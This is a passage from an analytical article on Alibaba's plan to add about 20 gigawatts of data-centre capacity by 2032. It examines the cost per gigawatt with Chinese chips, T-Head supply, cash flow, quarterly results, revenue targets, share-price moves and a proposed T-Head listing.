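| 4 gigawatts | 31% | 2.7 gigawatts |
| 5 gigawatts | 26% | 2.5 gigawatts |

Alibaba would have to add about 16 gigawatts over six years, or 2.5 to 3 gigawatts a year. The starting point makes little difference to this total.

The capacity Alibaba wants to add by 2032 is a lot for one company but not by American standards. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield counts 37.7 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*. Alibaba's planned addition equals about 42% of that. SpaceX plans to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026 to more than 10 in 2027, adding over 8 gigawatts in about 18 months. Alibaba would take three years to add that much, though both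 expansions are still only plans.

### Sites and shortages

Wu named no sites for the new capacity. At the same conference, Alibaba Cloud announced plans for its first cloud regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands, and for more data centres in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong, according to *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* (Woollacott, 2026). The new regions are for customers who want their data kept in their own country. Alibaba Cloud already has 107 availability zones in 31 regions. Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network, so that a fault in one zone doesn't stop the others.

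These regions probably account for little of the 20 gigawatts, since a new one often starts with tens of megawatts. The US rule of November 2026 also makes it hard to fill them with Nvidia chips, because it requires a licence above about 760 H200s, which draw only about one megawatt. For any large AI site abroad, Alibaba would need either a US licence or enough Chinese chips. Most of the capacity is more likely to go to places such as Ulanqab and Zhongwei, where Alibaba already runs its M890 clusters.

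Wu also said at the conference that medium- and long-term demand far exceeded what Alibaba could supply. Component prices support his complaint of industry-wide shortages. Alibaba cited more expensive chip components as one reason for its higher capital spending in both the June and September quarters, so some of the increase covered rising prices rather than extra capacity.

AI chips are the item in shortest supply. If half of the 16 new gigawatts are for AI and each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of supporting equipment, Alibaba would need 5.3 million chips, or about 890,000 a year. In the spring, T-Head was shipping them at a rate of about 360,000 a year, many of them for Alibaba's outside cloud customers. Wu expects the great majority of Alibaba's new AI chips to come from T-Head after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*.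 He also said that Alibaba would buy more kinds of chip for inference, including from other Chinese makers. Alibaba will have to buy from other makers unless T-Head finds far more foundry and memory capacity than it has had so far.

### What 20 gigawatts would cost

In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Alibaba can't buy most of those products, so its costs will be different.

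The Atlas 350, which costs about $16,000 and uses 600 watts per card, gives a rough idea of the cost with Chinese chips. If cooling, networks and other equipment add 50% to the power needed, a gigawatt would run 1.1 million cards, which would cost about $18 billion. The total would be $28 billion per gigawatt, assuming another $10 billion for buildings, power equipment, ordinary processors and networks. The $10 billion is an assumption, set below American prices because construction is cheaper in China.

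At these prices, 16 gigawatts would cost between $450 billion and $880 billion, or $75 billion to $147 billion a year. The low figure would also buy much less computing power, because the Atlas cards do much less arithmetic per watt. Both figures would be lower if ordinary servers make up a large part of the plan.

The table compares this with the money Alibaba has announced, raised or spent.

| | Amount | Capacity at $28 billion per gigawatt | Capacity at $55 billion per gigawatt |
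|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year programme | $53 billion | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.0 gigawatts |
| Share sale, August 2026 | $10.2 billion | 0.4 gigawatts | 0.2 gigawatts |
| Capital spending, June and September quarters of 2026 | $17.5 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | 0.3 gigawatts |
| Cash and liquid investments, 30 September 2026 | $73 billion | 2.6 gigawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |

The three-year programme is Alibaba's 2025 commitment to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure. In November of that year, Wu said the sum might be "on the small side" and dismissed worries about overinvestment, which Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had raised earlier, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Shares Dip Despite Stronger AI-Driven Cloud Sales for September Quarter*. By then Alibaba had spent about 120 billion yuan over four quarters. It spent almost as much, 118 billion, in the two quarters to September 2026.

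That is about $35 billion a year. Alibaba would have to spend two to four times as much to reach 20 gigawatts by 2032. If it kept spending at its present rate, it would have between 8 and 12 gigawatts by then, including the 4 it may have now.

Yet Wu told analysts in November that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment, Yicai Global reported. That is hard to reconcile with the September target. T-Head's chips could turn out much cheaper than Huawei's, or landlords could pay for the buildings and lease them to Alibaba, which would still count as their operator. But buildings are the smaller part of the cost, and leasing only spreads the expense over time. The two statements would be easiest to reconcile if Alibaba lowered the target.

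At its present rate of spending, Alibaba is not about to run short of money. Its free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus capital spending, was negative by 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and by 34.5 billion in the September quarter, a total of 79 billion. The August share sale covered most of this by raising about 68 billion. According to Sean, Alibaba expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028. If outflows stay at the September level until then, they will use about 240 billion yuan, half of Alibaba's cash and liquid investments. Building at the pace of the 20-gigawatt plan would add at least $40 billion a year to spending, and the cash would run out around the end of 2027.

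### Why profit fell by 75% and then tripled

Alibaba's quarterly net income fell 75%, from 42.4 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 10.4 billion a year later, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Several accounts of the September announcements mention this fall alongside Alibaba's spending, but the almost $10 billion it put into infrastructure in the June quarter of 2026 can't have directly caused much of it. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it is used, rather than deducting the full price from profit at purchase. Equipment bought for $10 billion and used for five years therefore reduces profit by about $0.5 billion each quarter.

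The filing gives other causes. Alibaba made less from selling investments and from changes in the value of those it held. It also wrote down goodwill, the amount it had paid for businesses above the value of their assets, and set aside a provision. Together with smaller items, these charges came to 8.5 billion yuan. Adjusted profit, which leaves out such items, still fell by 38%.

AI accounts for much of that smaller fall. The laboratories and applications lost 13.9 billion yuan, compared with 3.2 billion a year earlier, and the extra 10.6 billion equals a third of the whole drop in net income. The loss came mostly from the cost of developing and running models and attracting users, in addition to Alibaba's spending on data centres. Profit from the cloud business rose by 3.2 billion yuan, and the shopping business earned about the same as before.

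In the next quarter net profit more than tripled from a year earlier, to 64.5 billion yuan, but this is also a poor guide to the AI business. Operating profit was only 29.1 billion yuan, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*, so more than half of the net profit must have come from outside Alibaba's operations, presumably from investments. Adjusted profit barely changed, from 20.7 billion yuan in the June quarter to 19.9 billion in the September quarter. Of the two AI segments, the laboratories and applications lost 8.2 billion yuan more than the cloud earned in the June quarter, but only 1.7 billion more in the September quarter.

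### The November results

On 19 November, Alibaba published its first results since the conference. Its cloud business did better than analysts had expected, with revenue from AI Cloud and Compute Services up 53% from a year earlier to 61 billion yuan. Global Times reported that AI products accounted for 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion), and that their revenue had at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

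Executives had said that AI products would reach annualised revenue of $10 billion in that quarter. The actual figure was $10.7 billion, four times the quarter's $2.67 billion. AI products still made up only 29% of cloud revenue. Cloud revenue grew by 12.5 billion yuan between the June and September quarters, of which AI products contributed 5.5 billion. Other services contributed the rest, though some of that may be due to AI, because agents also use ordinary processors, storage and databases.

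Revenue from outside customers grew by 64%. Recurring outside revenue, which excludes one-off equipment sales, grew slightly faster, by 67%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, so those sales did not inflate the 64% figure. Growth had also been speeding up for a year. Outside cloud revenue grew by 29% in the September quarter of 2025 and 35% in the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the March earnings call. Alibaba reported growth of 40% for the March quarter of 2026 and 45% for the June quarter.

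Capital spending fell about 25% from the June quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan, though it was 60% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba attributed part of the drop to the timing of its purchases. It may also have been unable to get the chips it wanted, since a company that says it can't meet demand would not normally choose to spend less.

### Slower growth until T-Head's chips arrive

On the call, Wu forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, which starts in April 2027. Sean reported this as a slowdown and, like 王, added that Wu might cut the 20-gigawatt target. Yicai Global gives the same range but writes that the growth target "remains" 30% to 45%, implying that Alibaba had kept an existing target. Both can be true, since a target set when growth was 40% would mean a slowdown once growth had reached 53%. Growth within that range would be roughly back to its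 rate in the first half of 2026.

Sean attributes the trouble to chips rather than demand. The November rule limits the foreign computing power that Alibaba can use, and Wu said it would affect the next year's products and services. T-Head's replacement, the V900, won't be in large-scale use before the second quarter of 2027. Growth should return to more than 50% after that, and Yicai Global gives the timing as the second half of 2028.

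The evidence mostly supports Wu's explanation that short supply, rather than weak demand, is holding back growth. Revenue from outside customers was accelerating when he spoke, and 陈 reported that cloud customers had paid more in advance, which people rarely do for something they can easily get elsewhere. But if the cloud business needs the V900 to grow faster, growth should recover within a few months of the chip's arrival. Wu's forecast puts more than a year between the two, which suggests that Alibaba expects T-Head's output to rise slowly. He also said that T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own model training and a few close partners, which would leave less for ordinary cloud customers.

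Wu was more optimistic about profit. He expects margins in cloud and AI to improve a lot by 2028, as Alibaba replaces the chips it buys with its own. He also said T-Head's chips should be able to handle all of the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027. The V900 is due to enter production only that quarter, so the first such runs would have to use M890s.

### Can the revenue pay for it?

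In March 2026, Alibaba set a goal for cloud and AI revenue from outside customers to pass $100 billion over the next five years, according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The target must be annual revenue, because the cloud business and AI laboratories together now take in about $39 billion a year. If three-quarters of that comes from outside customers, five years without growth would bring in $146 billion.

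Outside revenue has to grow about 32% annually to rise from $29 billion a year to $100 billion by early 2031. That rate is near the bottom of Wu's range for next year, so the goal looks attainable if demand holds up.

Citigroup estimated that 20 gigawatts could bring Alibaba's cloud business more than $160 billion in annual revenue from outside customers. To reach that by 2032, this revenue would have to grow by about a third a year for six years. The estimate works out to about $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $7 billion today, assuming Alibaba now has 4 gigawatts. It therefore requires only that customers pay about as much per gigawatt in 2032 as they do now.

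A gigawatt of AI chips should earn more than a gigawatt of ordinary servers, because the chips cost more and rent for more. According to VectorShift's summary, Alibaba also predicts that companies' IT budgets, historically about 5% of their revenue, will grow to several times that size as agents spread. But a company that spent 15% of its revenue on IT would have to find another 10% of revenue, which is more than many companies make in profit. The money would have to come mostly from wages, so the prediction depends on agents doing the work of many employees.

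The main reason to expect less is competition, since every large cloud company is building data centres and the price of a token keeps falling. On the August earnings call, an Alibaba executive said that most of the value in AI was in chips and cloud infrastructure in the short term, but that this would change as the technology developed, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. In November Wu said he was more optimistic in the long run about products that combine models with applications. By Alibaba's own account, then, much of the profit may come from outside chips and cloud infrastructure by 2032, the date for which the data centres are planned.

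The claim that is hardest to accept is that Alibaba can recover its investment within three years. Suppose a gigawatt earns Citigroup's $8 billion a year and running it takes 30% of that, leaving $5.6 billion. (Electricity is a small part of this, about $0.5 billion at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.)

| Cost of one gigawatt | Time to recover it | Yearly revenue needed to recover it in three years |
|---|---|---|
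| $28 billion | 5 years | $13 billion |
| $55 billion | 10 years | $26 billion |

AI chips stay competitive for about five years, so even at the lower cost, Alibaba would have to replace the chips just as it finished recovering the cost of the chips and the building. To recover everything in three years, it would have to earn about $270 billion a year from the 20 gigawatts, far above Citigroup's estimate.

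The claim is more plausible if "investment" means only the chips. At $18 billion per gigawatt, they would pay for themselves in a little over three years. The claim may also describe present conditions, with customers queuing for capacity and paying in advance, but such shortages rarely last as long as a data centre.

### Investors' response

Alibaba's shares rose by 5.1% in Hong Kong on 22 September, to their highest price in a month, and gained less in New York. Tencent, which had announced no chip, rose by more than 7% the same day, so investors were evidently buying shares in Chinese technology companies in general rather than reacting specifically to the V900. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the next day and the agreement to hold talks on AI gave them a reason to buy.

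Alibaba's announcements may still account for some of the rise, but the 5.1% gain isn't evidence of that, because Tencent, its closest rival, gained 7% the same day. The one-month high only means that the shares were back at a price they had reached in August, the month of the share sale. Measuring the chip's effect would require subtracting the rest of the sector's movement from Alibaba's gain, and subtracting Tencent's gain alone leaves a negative number.

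Alibaba's shares jumped when its results came out before the New York market opened on 19 November, then fell sharply, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). The results gave investors grounds for both moves. Cloud revenue was 2% above forecasts and revenue from the AI laboratories and applications was 26% above them, but adjusted profit was 25% below. A year earlier, the shares had also slipped after a quarter in which cloud revenue grew by 34%, TMTPost reported. Investors seem to want the growth but dislike its cost, and on the call Wu forecast slower growth in the next fiscal year and no positive free cash flow until 2028.

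### The T-Head listing

T-Head's share sale could let investors back Alibaba's chips without also backing its shopping business. In March Alibaba called a listing possible but set no timetable, according to VectorShift. By the autumn the plan was to list in Hong Kong in 2027 and raise $2 billion to $3 billion, DoNews reported. That would pay for about a tenth of a gigawatt at the lower cost, too little to finance the data centres. It would help T-Head pay for chip design and give it shares of its own to offer engineers.

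VectorShift puts T-Head's revenue at 10 billion yuan a year, about $1.5 billion. T-Head was shipping AI chips at a rate of 360,000 a year in the spring, so its revenue per chip was at most 28,000 yuan ($4,100), a quarter of the Atlas 350's price. That figure is low partly because most of the chips were older models. T-Head may also charge Alibaba Cloud very little. If so, the cloud's margins look better than they would at market prices, T-Head's look worse, and the estimate of $28 billion per gigawatt overstates what Alibaba pays.

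A listing would make that arrangement harder to maintain. T-Head's new shareholders would want it to charge Alibaba Cloud the full price and to sell to whoever pays most, whereas Wu wants low costs and first access to the best chips for Qwen. Hong Kong's rules require a listed company to disclose large dealings with its controlling shareholder, and often to have its other shareholders approve them. Alibaba could still set T-Head's strategy, but it would have to explain the prices Alibaba Cloud pays for the chips.
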